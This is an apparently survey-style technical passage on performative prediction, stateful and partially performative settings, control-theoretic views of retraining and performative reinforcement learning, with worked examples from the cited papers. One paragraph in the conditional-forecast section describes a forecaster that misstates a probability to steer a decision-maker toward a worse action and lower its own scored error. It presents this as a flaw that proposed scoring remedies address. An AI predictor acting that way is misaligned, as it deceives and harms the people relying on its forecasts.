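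### Three ways to identify the effect

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three conditions under which the records are enough. All three apply to outcome performativity, where a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it is about.

The simplest is randomness in the predictions. If the bank adds random noise to ŷ, applicants with the same debts get different predictions, and in the example their outcomes differ by half as much as their predictions do. The bank can then evaluate any new model whose prediction for each person falls within the range the old model could have given. Some systems already add noise to protect privacy. But a lender would have to charge people partly random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation is an obstacle to this.

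Randomizing can also take many people. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning yes-or-no predictions by coin flip before training any model, then testing whether outcomes differ between the two groups. If the outcome rates in the groups are α₀ and α₁, with sum s and difference d, they estimate the number of people required in each group as

N = 3.841 × (2s − s²)/(2d²).

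For default rates of 10% and 12%, N is about 1,900. At this size, the expected test statistic only just reaches the threshold for significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. The test can also miss effects when predictions make some people more likely to default and others less likely, because these effects can cancel out.

The second condition is that the deployed model is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a model overparameterized. Suppose the bank uses ŷ = 2x + x², so y = x + 0.5ŷ = 2x + 0.5x². If the direct effect of debts is known to be linear, the curve in the outcomes can only have come from the predictions. The coefficient of x² is half as large in the outcomes as in the predictions, so the strength of the predictions' effect is 0.5. But the same data would arise if predictions had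 no effect and the direct effect of debts were 2x + 0.5x², so the bank has to rule out that possibility on other grounds.

The third condition is that predictions take only a few distinct values. Suppose the bank predicts 1 for debts above 3 and 0 otherwise. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are almost identical, but their outcomes jump from 3 to 3.5. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Such a cutoff breaks the sensitivity assumption behind the convergence theorem, but here it lets us estimate the prediction's effect. The estimate applies only near the cutoff unless the effect does not depend on a person's features.

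Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions with features from US census records and simulated outcomes, using 200,000 samples and ten repetitions. They generated training data with one predictor, then switched to a very different one fitted to shuffled incomes. When the first predictor was linear and deterministic, a learner trained with its predictions attributed the whole outcome to them and did worse after the switch than one trained without them. When they added noise, used second-degree features or rounded the predictions, the learner trained with the predictions was as accurate as one trained on data from the new predictor.

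In further tests with α = 0.5, a small amount of noise was enough. When the direct relationship was a neural network with three hidden units, the recorded predictions became useful once the deployed network had more than three hidden units. The simulated outcomes always had the additive form that the theory assumes, so the experiments confirm that the method works with finite data but don't show that real lending data meet the conditions.

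### Measuring a platform's influence from outside

A regulator who wants to know how a video platform's recommendations affect viewing usually can't randomize them. The platform's records are hard to interpret because past viewing influences both what it recommends and what people watch next. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, deal with this by modelling how viewing and recommendations develop over time. Let x_t be a user's viewing in week t and u_t the platform's recommendations:

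x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t,

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1}).

The term ξ_t stands for outside events, such as news or new trends. The regulator wants to learn g. All four functions can be deterministic.

Suppose two users both watched five hours of cooking videos this week, but one watched two hours the week before and the other eight. The platform also takes its earlier recommendations into account, so it now recommends four cooking videos to the first user and six to the second. If the first then watches 4.1 hours on average and the second 4.9, the two extra recommendations added 0.8 hours.

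The comparison needs one outside shock that makes the users' viewing differ in the earlier week and another that brings it to the same level this week. Cheng and colleagues prove that two such shocks in consecutive weeks are enough to identify the effect if they can produce any level of viewing and the platform responds strongly enough to viewing. With fewer than two, the effect is not identifiable in some systems. If all the relationships are linear, one shock is enough, provided the regulator observes at least two earlier weeks and the platform's responses meet a condition similar to one in control theory.

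Cheng and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommendation system with 2,000 users, 1,000 items and four topics. Users rated an item one point higher if they had seen its topic in their last three recommendations. For one user and one topic, the method estimated the average rating under a standard recommender as 4.74 with repeated resampling and 4.68 without it. Cheng and colleagues put the true value at 4.76, but they ignored the simulator's maximum rating of 5. If that limit also applies to the raised ratings, the true value is about 4.71, which is still close to both estimates.

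These estimates adjusted for only one previous step, although the simulated users remembered three. Adjusting for all three failed because, in 751 steps, 4 of the 27 histories the method had to compare never occurred together with the chosen recommendation. The simplified model of the user was therefore more useful than the correct one.

The basic theorem requires the shocks in different weeks to be independent, so the main danger in real data is an outside event that lasts more than a week. For example, a month-long football tournament would raise both viewing and recommendations, and the regulator could mistake its effect for the platform's.

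### Exploration as an experiment

A reinforcement learning agent that explores runs its own experiment. It draws each action from π(a | s), using probabilities that depend only on the state it observes, so no hidden factor influences both the action and its result. The results that follow an action in a given state are therefore the action's effects, which means that P(s′ | s, a) equals P(s′ | s, do(a)). The coverage conditions of off-policy learning correspond to overlap in causal inference, which requires that similar cases sometimes receive different treatments.

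A bank with a fixed scoring rule lacks this variation because identical applicants always get identical predictions. But the bank knows exactly how it chose each prediction, so no hidden factor can mislead it. Doctors may treat similar patients differently, but for reasons their records leave out, so hidden factors can mislead an agent that learns from those records.

The bank can still explore by deploying different models, which is what the bandit algorithms do at a cost in regret. Sometimes it can avoid this by recording how people act on its predictions. Boeken and colleagues consider a prediction that affects the outcome only through an action a, such as a doctor's choice of treatment. If the features x account for everything else that influences both the action and the outcome, the expected outcome under a new model θ′ is

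E[Y | x, do(θ′)] = the sum over a of E[Y | x, a] × P(a | x, do(θ′)).

The first factor comes from existing records. To measure the second, the hospital can show one doctor the new prediction and record the treatment they would choose. Meanwhile, another doctor, who hasn't seen the prediction, decides what treatment the patient gets. Boeken and colleagues point out that when the set of actions is finite, this is a form of off-policy evaluation for contextual bandits.

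It also has the same weakness. In the alarm simulation, they use the formula before deployment to estimate that the retrained model would raise the rate of bad outcomes by 47 percentage points. But as they describe the simulation, staff had helped everyone at high risk, so the data contain no high-risk people who went without help. The estimate depends on extending a curve fitted to low-risk people.

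A predictor could also foresee its own influence without any training update that rewards it for using that influence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes training a predictor on statements about interventions, so that users can ask what its outputs would cause. The objective for each training run excludes those consequences. If someone later observes them, they enter only as ordinary data for a later run.

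### When people change their features

The conditions for learning from recorded predictions don't cover applicants who alter their own records. Research on strategic classification does, and *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) treats each change as an intervention. In its example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule has improved the applicants' skill. If skilled engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions change the prediction but not the skill, which the paper calls gaming.

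"Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that anyone who can reliably design rules that produce improvement can also work out which variables cause which. Suppose two variables, A and B, are directly related, but the direction of causation is unknown. Ask the designer for a rule that improves B when people can change only A. If A causes B, such a rule exists, under the mild assumption that some change in A raises B. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B, and the designer has to report failure. Repeating this for every related pair reveals the direction of every arrow in the causal graph, which observational data alone can't do in general.

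Miller and colleagues stress that finding good rules is still possible, but a designer can't expect to do it without some causal reasoning. Avoiding features that don't cause the outcome is no substitute for that reasoning, since a rule based on a test score can still produce improvement if studying is the easiest way to raise the score.

In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) get around the result for linear relationships by letting the decision-maker try a sequence of rules and observe how people respond. Deploying a rule is then an experiment, much like exploration in reinforcement learning.

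Performative prediction includes strategic classification as a special case but requires less detail. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) says the main difference is that performative prediction assumes people's features respond smoothly to the model, instead of describing what people want. Under the usual conditions, this assumption is enough for retraining to find a stable model, but that model may be one that everybody games. A bank that knew D(θ) for every rule could distinguish gaming from real improvement without a causal graph, because D(θ) includes the average outcome. The theorem is about a designer who has data only from before anyone adapted.

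### Forecasts conditional on an action

Another approach is to change what the model predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of Covid-19 cases. If officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works, no forecast is correct, because officials prevent the cases when the forecast is high and allow them when it is low. The forecaster can instead predict many cases without distancing and few with it, which is correct whatever officials do.

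A forecast conditional on distancing works because it affects cases only through distancing. Boeken and colleagues (2025) prove that if an analyst knows only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the conditioning variables block every path from the forecast to the outcome. Such a forecast resembles the transition probabilities of an MDP, which give the result of each action, while the policy determines which action is taken.

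Conditioning removes the forecast's influence on the quantity it predicts, but the forecaster can still gain by influencing which action is chosen. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 under action 0 and 0.25 under action 1, and a decision-maker who wants the event picks the action with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks action 0, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely claims that the probability under action 0 is only 0.2, the decision-maker picks action 1, which is worse for the decision-maker but lowers the forecaster's expected error to 0.19. Nobody tests the false claim, because action 0 is never taken.

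The forecaster gains because the event is easier to predict under action 1. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules can't prevent such manipulation in general. One of their remedies is to score only the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, leaving out the variance of the outcome. The scorer doesn't know the true probability, but can estimate the squared gap without bias from two or more outcomes for each action taken. In the coin example, this score would make the stable model, θ = 0.25, the best one, because its forecasts match the actual frequencies and making the coin more predictable no longer improves the score.

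In the example with two actions, the honest and dishonest forecasters would both score a perfect zero, because the false claim is never tested. If every action has some chance of happening whatever the forecast, the claim can be tested, which closes this loophole too. Boeken and colleagues prove that a single round of retraining then gives a conditional forecast that is correct, stable and optimal under the new score, if the model class contains the correct forecast. Reweighting trajectories in an ordinary MDP gave a similar result for similar reasons. Stable and optimal policies coincided after one round because the data covered every action and the result of each action didn't depend on the policy.

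The bank's forecasts conditional on the interest rate would still fail if applicants changed their records to suit the scoring rule. Applicants would be reacting to the rule rather than to the interest rate, so the same record at the same rate could indicate a different risk under a different rule.

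## Populations with memory and the comparison with control theory

The basic framework assumes that people respond only to the model now in use. But people take time to notice a new scoring rule, and they keep habits formed under earlier ones. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) therefore lets the data depend on earlier deployments too. In this version, called stateful performative prediction, the learner faces a changing state, as in a full MDP.

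### Limiting distributions and stable pairs

Let d_t be the data distribution in round t and θ_t the model deployed in that round. Brown and colleagues replace the distribution map with a transition map, Tr, which takes the previous distribution and the new model and returns the next distribution:

d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t).

The previous distribution carries all the memory. In one of their examples, the population consists of several groups that hear about new models at different speeds, so one group reacts to the current model, another to the previous one, and so on. In another, only part of the population adjusts in each round:

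d_t = λd_{t−1} + (1 − λ)D(θ_t).

Here λ is the share of the old distribution that persists. With λ = 0, this is the basic framework.

If the bank keeps deploying the same model θ, the population may settle at a limiting distribution d_θ, which further deployments of θ leave unchanged, so Tr(d_θ; θ) = d_θ. A model and its limiting distribution form a stable pair if no other model has a lower loss on that distribution. The long-term risk of θ is Risk(θ, d_θ), its expected loss once the population has settled, and Brown and colleagues call a model optimal if it minimizes this risk. These are the earlier definitions of stability and optimality with d_θ in place of D(θ).

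Their convergence theorem limits how strongly the next distribution can depend on both the previous distribution and the model. Suppose that changing the previous distribution by a distance a and the model by a distance b moves the next distribution by at most ε(a + b). If ε is below 1, every model has exactly one limiting distribution, and the population approaches it from any starting point. Retraining on the latest data, without waiting for the population to settle, converges to a unique stable pair if

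ε(1 + β/m) < 1,

where β is the smoothness of the loss and m its strong convexity. Without memory, εβ/m < 1 was enough.

A small example shows that the stricter condition is necessary. Everyone has the same outcome y, the loss is the squared error (so β = m), and the outcome follows

y_t = 1 + εy_{t−1} + εθ_t.

Retraining sets each model equal to the last outcome, so θ_{t+1} = 1 + 2εθ_t. Each round multiplies the gap between successive models by 2ε, so retraining converges only if ε is below 1/2.

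The condition is stricter because the effects of a deployment accumulate. If the bank raises θ by 1 and keeps it there, the outcome rises by ε at once, by a further ε² in the next round because the previous outcome was higher, and so on, for a total of ε/(1 − ε). Brown and colleagues prove that the distance between two models' limiting distributions is at most ε/(1 − ε) times the distance between the models. Replacing ε with ε/(1 − ε) in the memoryless condition gives exactly their condition. The same substitution in the memoryless bound on the distance between stable and optimal models gives their bound, 2L_zε/(m(1 − ε)).

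The condition can be stricter than necessary when a population merely reacts slowly. Suppose the coin's bias adjusts gradually, with λ = 0.8. This persistence alone makes the sensitivity in the theorem at least 0.8, so the condition fails, because 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 is above 1. But retraining still converges when the coin's own feedback strength is 0.2. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable value by 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, compared with 0.2 when the population adjusts at once.

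The bank could also wait for the population to settle before each retraining. Brown and colleagues tested this in a simulation with three groups, each a copy of the credit records that Perdomo and colleagues had used. Waiting until all three groups had caught up required fewer retraining runs when reactions were weak or moderate, but retraining in every round took less time in all the settings they tried. With retraining in every round, the group that heard about new models first received 2.37% more favourable predictions over the first ten rounds than the group that heard last. With waiting, the difference was 2.09%.

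Brown and colleagues concede that an institution has no clear way to check whether a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is. They therefore present their guarantees as conditional, saying that retraining is sensible if the world doesn't react too strongly to the model or to its own history.

### The population as the state of an MDP

Stateful performative prediction translates into an MDP. The state is the current distribution d, the action is the deployed model θ, and the next state is Tr(d; θ). The reward is minus the loss on the new distribution, −Risk(θ, Tr(d; θ)). The MDP for the basic framework had only one state, so a deterministic policy was a single model, but here a policy can choose a different model for each distribution.

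Brown and colleagues regard performative prediction as a special case of reinforcement learning, but they want to know when ordinary retraining is good enough. Their definition of an optimal model compares only strategies that deploy one model forever. A small example shows what this leaves out. An online service has two models, and its users' trust is either high or low:

| Trust before the round | Model | Loss | Trust after the round |
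|---|---|---|---|
| High | Aggressive | 0 | Low |
| High | Cautious | 0.4 | High |
| Low | Aggressive | 1 | Low |
| Low | Cautious | 0.4 | High |

If each data point records a user's trust before and after the round, a transition map can represent this table. The cautious model is the best fixed model, with a long-term risk of 0.4, compared with 1 for the aggressive model. But the service can do better by deploying the aggressive model when trust is high and the cautious one when trust is low. Its losses then alternate between 0 and 0.4, for an average of 0.2.

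Retraining does worse than either strategy. It picks the model that would have done best in the previous round, when trust may have been different. Starting from high trust and the aggressive model, the service loses 0, then 1, then 0.4 twice, and the cycle repeats, for an average loss of 0.45 per round.

In this example, the service needs to know the current level of trust but doesn't need to plan ahead, because the model with the lower immediate loss is always the right choice. Now suppose that the cautious model loses 1.1 when trust is low, perhaps because suspicious users ignore it. A service that minimizes its immediate loss will deploy the aggressive model once, lose its users' trust, and then lose 1 in every round, because regaining trust would mean losing 1.1 in the next round. The best long-term policy is to accept the loss of 1.1 once and then stay cautious, losing 0.4 per round.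 A fixed model is therefore optimal in the long run, but a service that starts with low trust will choose it only if it gives weight to later rounds.

### Waiting for drivers to respond

In *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) look for the decision with the lowest long-term risk when a share λ of the old distribution persists in each round. Their algorithms hold each decision fixed for n rounds before updating it. By then, only a share λⁿ of the earlier distribution remains, so n needs to grow only logarithmically with the desired accuracy.

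One of their algorithms receives only the loss, so it varies the decision in random directions to estimate which way the loss falls. The other is also given how the data shift when the decision changes, and uses this to calculate both terms of the performative gradient. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the squared distance to the optimum takes four times as many rounds for the first algorithm and twice as many for the second. Both results require the performative risk to be strongly convex, which is a stronger assumption than a strongly convex loss.

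They tested the algorithms on data from SFpark, a San Francisco pilot project that adjusted parking prices block by block to keep 60–80% of spaces occupied. For one block of Beach Street, they estimated that a $1 price increase would eventually lower occupancy by about 16 percentage points, with λ = 0.959 per week. SFpark changed prices about every eight weeks, but at this λ only 28% of a price change's effect appears in that time. An operator that treats the latest occupancy as the full response will therefore badly underestimate the effect.

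In the simulations, both algorithms brought occupancy closer to a 70% target than SFpark had, and at lower average prices. But Ray and colleagues simulated drivers' response to price as a straight line fitted to SFpark's initial and final prices and occupancies, so the results depend on real drivers responding the same way. For one block, the fitted line implied that higher prices attracted more cars, and neither SFpark nor the algorithms did well there.

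Ray and colleagues point out that they seek the best single decision, whereas reinforcement learning seeks a policy that depends on the state. The difference matters while drivers are still adjusting to a new price. Suppose the Beach Street block is 90% full and the best long-term price is $1.27 above the current one. Raising the price by $1.27 will eventually bring occupancy down to 70%, but after eight weeks the block will still be 84% full. If the city instead raises the price by $4.48 for eight weeks and then cuts it to $1.27 above the original, occupancy reaches 70% after eight weeks and stays there.

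### Arbitrary histories and outside changes

Some populations may never settle, however long the learner waits. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, allow the data in each round to depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. Since a model may have no limiting distribution, they define stability for a whole sequence of models. A sequence θ_1, …, θ_T is performatively stable if

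average of Risk(θ_t, d_t) ≤ lowest average of Risk(θ, d_t) for any single θ + a gap that vanishes as T grows.

In other words, no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the sequence produced. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the loss is bounded, every no-regret algorithm produces such a sequence in expectation. A no-regret algorithm guarantees a vanishing gap of this kind for any sequence of losses. If the loss is strongly convex and its gradients are bounded, one such algorithm refits the model in each round to all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest data.

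This guarantee requires almost no assumptions about the population, but it compares models on data that stay fixed. In the second version of the trust example, a service that always deploys the aggressive model to distrustful users loses 1 per round. The cautious model would have lost 1.1 on the same data, so the sequence is stable. But if the service had switched to the cautious model, it would have regained its users' trust and lost only 0.4 per round from then on.

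The best fixed model can also be unstable under the definition. In the original version, always deploying the cautious model is not stable, because the aggressive model would have had zero loss on the same trusting users. Alternating between the models is stable, because its average loss of 0.2 is lower than either model would have had on the resulting data. Brown and colleagues had already remarked that regret lacks a clear interpretation when the environment can adapt to the learner.

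The data can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two kinds of change:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_tP_t.

P_t is a distribution that the model doesn't affect, and α_t is its share of the data. This formula doesn't include earlier models, so the population has no memory of them, but the stable model can change each round.

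The outside share, α_t, weakens the feedback. Lee and Zrnic prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α_t)εβ/m. For a coin with ε = 1.5, retraining diverges, but if half the population never reacts to the forecast, the factor falls to 0.75 and retraining converges.

The disadvantage is that the stable model moves whenever outside conditions change. For retraining, the total excess performative risk relative to these stable models is at most a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance the stable model travels. In a simulation based on credit records, a larger outside share raised the excess risk when P_t changed at random each round and lowered it when P_t stayed the same. A bank that retrains often can therefore keep up with a slow recession without knowing whether the recession or its own model changed the data,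 but it can't keep up with a market that jumps unpredictably between updates.

### Planning for a population that can't be reset

Chen and Hanasusanto go further in *Online Performative Decision Making with Latent Distribution States* by holding the learner responsible for how its actions change the population. They measure regret by comparing the learner's total reward with that of a planner who knows the transitions and rewards from the start and chooses the best possible action in each round. A learner that collects small rewards now but leaves the population in a bad state therefore has high regret.

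A distribution is usually too complicated to plan with, so Chen and Hanasusanto assume that a short list of averages, x, contains everything about it that affects the rewards and the next x. For a health service, these averages might include how common a disease is and how many patients follow their treatment. In each round, the learner estimates x from a sample, chooses an action and observes the rewards. The reward and the next x are linear combinations of known functions of x and the action, with weights the learner has to discover.

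Because there is only one population, the learner can't undo a bad experiment. Chen and Hanasusanto therefore assume recoverability. For any two states x and y, and any action in x, some action in y must give a reward that differs by at most L‖x − y‖ and lead to a next state at most α‖x − y‖ away from the one that follows x, with α below 1. By repeatedly choosing matching actions, a learner that starts in y can follow one that starts in x more and more closely. Its total reward falls short by at most L‖x − y‖(1 + α + α² + …) = L‖x − y‖/(1 − α), so a small error in predicting the next state reduces future reward only slightly.

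Their algorithm explores optimistically. It plans as if the most favourable predictions consistent with the data were true, so it tries actions that might turn out well. But it discards any predicted transition that recoverability rules out, because otherwise it might aim for a favourable state that doesn't exist. If the samples are large enough, its regret over H rounds grows roughly as √H, so its average loss per round compared with the perfect planner approaches zero as H grows.

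Without recoverability, no algorithm can guarantee this. Suppose that deploying one of two models will permanently win users' trust and deploying the other will permanently lose it, and the existing data don't show which is which. The learner can find out only by deploying one of them, which makes the result irreversible. If each round of lost trust adds 1 to the loss, a learner that guesses has an expected regret of (H − 1)/2. Chen and Hanasusanto prove that every algorithm has at least this much expected regret in some cases within a simple class of linear systems.

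In the main synthetic test, the state follows x_{t+1} = 0.7x_t + 0.1a_t and the reward is x + 1.2a − 2a². An action of 0.3 maximizes the immediate reward, but a larger action also raises x and therefore later rewards, so the best action is about 0.383 except near the end. The new algorithm had lower regret than both an algorithm that always treated its current estimates as correct and an optimistic one that discarded no transitions.

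However, the test is mainly evidence that the algorithm explores well, and it shows little about the value of responding to the state. Each unit of x adds the same amount of future reward whatever the action, so the best action doesn't depend on x. The learner also observed x directly instead of estimating it from samples.

### Retraining as a feedback loop

Control theory is the study of how to steer systems that change over time. A controller measures a system's output and uses it to set the next input, as a thermostat uses the temperature of a room to set the heating. In the coin example, the input is the deployed value θ and the output is the observed value q = μ + εθ. Retraining is a simple controller that sets the next input equal to the last output.

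If θ is 0.1 above its stable value, q is 0.1ε above it, and so is the next θ. The feedback strength ε is therefore the loop's gain, the factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks each time around. With a gain of 0.2, deviations quickly die out. Farina and Perdomo similarly describe the conditions of the retraining theorem as a feedback loop with a Lipschitz constant below 1.

If a share λ of the old distribution persists, the factor becomes λ + (1 − λ)ε:

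| Gain ε | Factor if the population adjusts at once | Factor if half the old distribution persists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2: settles quickly | 0.6: settles more slowly |
| 1.5 | 1.5: runs away | 1.25: runs away more slowly |
| −1.5 | −1.5: swings more and more widely | −0.25: settles |

When the gain is negative, a higher forecast lowers the outcome, as when an alarm prevents the event it predicts. Memory then stabilizes retraining, because the population moves only part of the way before the next model is deployed. In Brown and colleagues' example, by contrast, each outcome added to the next, and memory made retraining less stable.

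The bank can get the same stabilizing effect by moving θ only a fraction k of the way towards q. The factor is then 1 − k(1 − ε). With ε = −1.5, setting k to 0.4 makes the factor zero, so the bank reaches the stable value in one step. In general the right choice is k = 1/(1 − ε), which the bank can calculate only if it knows ε. With ε = 1.5 this gives k = −2, so the bank would have to move θ away from the observed frequency by twice the gap between them, which a learner that only reacts to its forecast errors has no reason to do.

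Knowing how the population responds also lets the controller choose a better target. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, it can move past the stable value of 0.25, where retraining stops, to the optimal value of 1/3.

*Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) develops a controller of this kind for a distribution that changes over time in response to decisions. Its algorithm combines samples from the current distribution with sensitivity matrices, which describe how the distribution responds to the decision, as ε does for the coin. The paper proves optimality guarantees for the algorithm in expectation and with high probability. It leaves open how to learn the sensitivities during deployment and how much errors in them would matter.

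The coin example shows roughly how much such errors matter. The bank that mistook the effect of a recession for feedback estimated ε as 0.3 and placed the optimum at 0.5. If it deploys that model, the performative risk is 0.2000, which is worse than the stable model's 0.1875. If the bank instead keeps measuring q and uses its estimate of ε only for the second gradient term, it settles at θ = 0.4, with a risk of 0.1860. This is slightly better than plain retraining, though worse than the optimal 0.1833, because the measurements partly correct for the wrong estimate.

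A reinforcement learner usually starts without such an estimate. It differs from a controller designed in advance mainly in this way, since both can choose actions based on the current state and take later effects into account.

### Linear systems and policies that change them

Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, show how a transition map leads to a standard model in control theory. They approximate the map by a straight line near an equilibrium, which gives

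x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t.

The state x_t stands for the data, the input u_t for the deployed model, and w_t for everything else. The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, and B describes the effect of the input. The coin with memory fits this form exactly, with A = λ, B = (1 − λ)ε and w_t = (1 − λ)μ. A constant input has a total effect of B/(1 − A) per unit, which is ε for the coin. In Brown and colleagues' example, A and B both equal ε, so the total effect is ε/(1 − ε).

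This form also shows where recoverability comes from. Suppose two copies of a system are in different states. If both receive the same input, the gap between them is multiplied by A at each step. A controller can adjust one copy's input by K times the gap, which changes the factor to A − BK. With A = 1.2 and B = 1, the gap grows by 20% per step under the same input, but K = 0.9 shrinks it to 30% of its size each step. Chen and Hanasusanto note that if inputs can be as large as necessary, recoverability amounts to this standard requirement.

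Real prices and interventions have limits, and a stricter sufficient condition for limited inputs is that ‖A − BK‖ + ‖B‖‖K‖ is below 1. By the triangle inequality, this sum is at least ‖A‖. The condition therefore holds only if gaps already shrink without adjustment, so it doesn't cover populations that would drift apart without control.

In the linear model above, A and B stay the same whatever the controller does. Cai and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails in practice. Other investors may copy a famous investor's strategy, which changes how prices move, and pedestrians and drivers may behave differently around self-driving cars. In what they call performative control, A varies randomly from step to step, with a distribution that depends on the policy.

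Their policy combines a fixed response to the current state with an adjustable response M to recent disturbances. They call M performatively stable if it has the lowest expected total cost when the distribution of the random variation in A is held fixed at the one M produces. Finding the optimal M is usually difficult because the problem isn't convex, so they look for a stable one.

They prove that retraining converges to a unique stable M under these assumptions:

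- The disturbances are bounded, independent and zero on average, and they vary in every direction.
- The cost of each step is strongly convex and smooth, with a limit on how fast its gradient grows.
- The variation in A is bounded, independent across steps and zero on average, and its distribution at step t has a limited sensitivity ε_t to the policy.
- A weighted sum of the sensitivities ε_t is below a threshold that depends on the costs and the disturbances.

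Early sensitivities get more weight because a change in the first step affects every later state. If the system remains strongly stable under any variation, a small unweighted sum of the sensitivities is enough. The limit on that sum approaches a constant as the number of steps grows, so the average sensitivity per step must be smaller over longer periods. If the system is unstable, early sensitivities must be exponentially smaller than late ones. For a system that grows by at least 10% per step over 60 steps, the limit on the sensitivity at the first step is about 3,000 times lower than at the last.

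Cai and colleagues tested this in a simulation of an investor who trades ten stocks over 60 days. They used the same set of sensitivities in increasing, decreasing and random order. In the stable system, gradient-step retraining approached the stable policy under all three orders. In the unstable system, it diverged under the decreasing and random orders, and the expected costs were much higher than under the increasing order.

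The theorem covers only part of the problem that motivates it. It assumes that the variation in A is zero on average under every policy, so a policy can change how unpredictable the system is but not how it behaves on average. A famous investor whose trades make price rises last longer would violate this assumption. The algorithm also has to observe A at every step, whereas an investor would normally see only prices and have to infer how they respond.

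## Reinforcement learning when the environment responds to the policy

In an ordinary MDP, a policy determines how often the agent reaches each state, but it doesn't change the transition probabilities or rewards for each action. In a policy-dependent environment, it changes those too. Suppose that people who see the can-collecting robot searching all day start taking their own cans to the bin, so that a search yields 2 cans on average instead of 3. The policy of searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low then has a value of 5 × 2 × 5/6 = 8.33, instead of the 12.5 calculated from the original rewards.

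One can separate the two effects by comparing the same action in the same state under different policies. If the expected reward or the probabilities of the next state differ, the environment responds to the policy. In the example, what people do with their cans depends on how often the robot generally searches, not on any single search. The reward therefore depends on the whole policy, unless the designer enlarges the state to include people's habits.

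Mandal and colleagues call learning in environments that respond to the policy performative reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a recommender system that changes both who uses it and how they use it.

### Stable and optimal policies

Let M(π) be the MDP that results from deploying the policy π, with transition probabilities P_π and rewards r_π. The states, the actions, the discount factor and the starting distribution stay the same. Write V(π′, M(π)) for the value of following π′ in the environment that π produces. Mandal and colleagues then define three notions:

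- The performative value of π is V(π, M(π)), its value in its own environment.
- A policy is performatively optimal if it has the highest performative value.
- A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy has a higher value in M(π).

These definitions match those for predictive models, with M(π) in place of the distribution map and −V(π′, M(π)) in place of Risk(θ′, D(θ)). Retraining also works the same way. After each deployment, the learner treats the resulting environment as fixed, finds the best policy for it, and deploys that policy.

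Stable and optimal policies can differ even with a single state. In Mandal and colleagues' example, the policy chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, and the rewards are

r(a) = 1/2 − εθ and r(b) = 1/2 + εθ,

where ε is positive and below 1/4. Whenever θ is above zero, b pays more than a, so the best reply is always to choose b. At θ = 0 both actions pay 1/2, so always choosing b is stable, and no other policy is. The average reward per step is

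θ(1/2 − εθ) + (1 − θ)(1/2 + εθ) = 1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ).

The stable policy therefore earns 1/2, while the optimal policy, θ = 1/4, earns 1/2 + ε/8.

With ε = 0.2, the optimal policy receives 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, an average of 0.525. A learner that retrains on these data will switch to b and expect 0.55, but after the switch b yields only 0.5. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms for predictive models, the switch gains 0.025 through learning and loses 0.05 through the shift in the environment. The optimal policy receives more because choosing a some of the time keeps the reward for b high. This involves no planning ahead, because there is only one state.

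### Why the supervised proof fails

The convergence proof for performative prediction compares two retrained models on the same data, which is possible because a learner can evaluate any model on any data. Occupancy measures are more constrained, because they must balance the flow into and out of every state, and that flow depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose the office changes so that a search drains the robot's high battery with probability 0.5 instead of 0.25. The policy that recharges on a low battery then has an occupancy of 5/7 on searching instead of 5/6, and no policy can produce the old occupancy measure. The best occupancy measure for one environment may therefore be impossible in the next.

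Mandal and colleagues still search over occupancy measures instead of policies, because the average of two optimal policies may not be optimal. An optimal policy can act badly in a state it never reaches. The average of two such policies may reach both of those states and act badly half the time in each. The average of two optimal occupancy measures for a fixed environment is always optimal, and they use this to prove that a stable occupancy measure exists if the environment's sensitivity to the policy is limited.

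Existence doesn't guarantee that retraining finds the stable measure. The value is linear in the occupancy measure, so a tiny change in rewards can switch the best choice from one action to another. To prevent such jumps, Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty. In round t, the learner chooses the occupancy measure d that maximizes

the sum over s and a of r_t(s, a) d(s, a) − (λ/2) × the sum over s and a of d(s, a)²,

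subject to the balance equations for the current transition probabilities P_t. Here λ is the weight of the penalty, which favours spreading visits over many states and actions.

The proof then turns to the dual problem, which attaches a multiplier h(s) to each state's balance equation. The multiplier works like an estimate of how valuable it is to be in that state. For given multipliers, the best occupancy measure is

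d(s, a) = (1/λ) × max(0, r_t(s, a) + γ × the average of h over the next states − h(s)).

The transition probabilities now appear in the objective instead of the constraints. The multipliers can be any numbers in any environment, so the learner searches the same set in every round. The penalty makes the dual problem strongly convex. The effect of a change in the transition probabilities can still grow without limit as the multipliers grow, but Mandal and colleagues show that the best multipliers always stay within a fixed bound, which is enough for the supervised argument to work. The multipliers therefore converge, and so do the occupancy measures.

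### How much regularization the theorem requires

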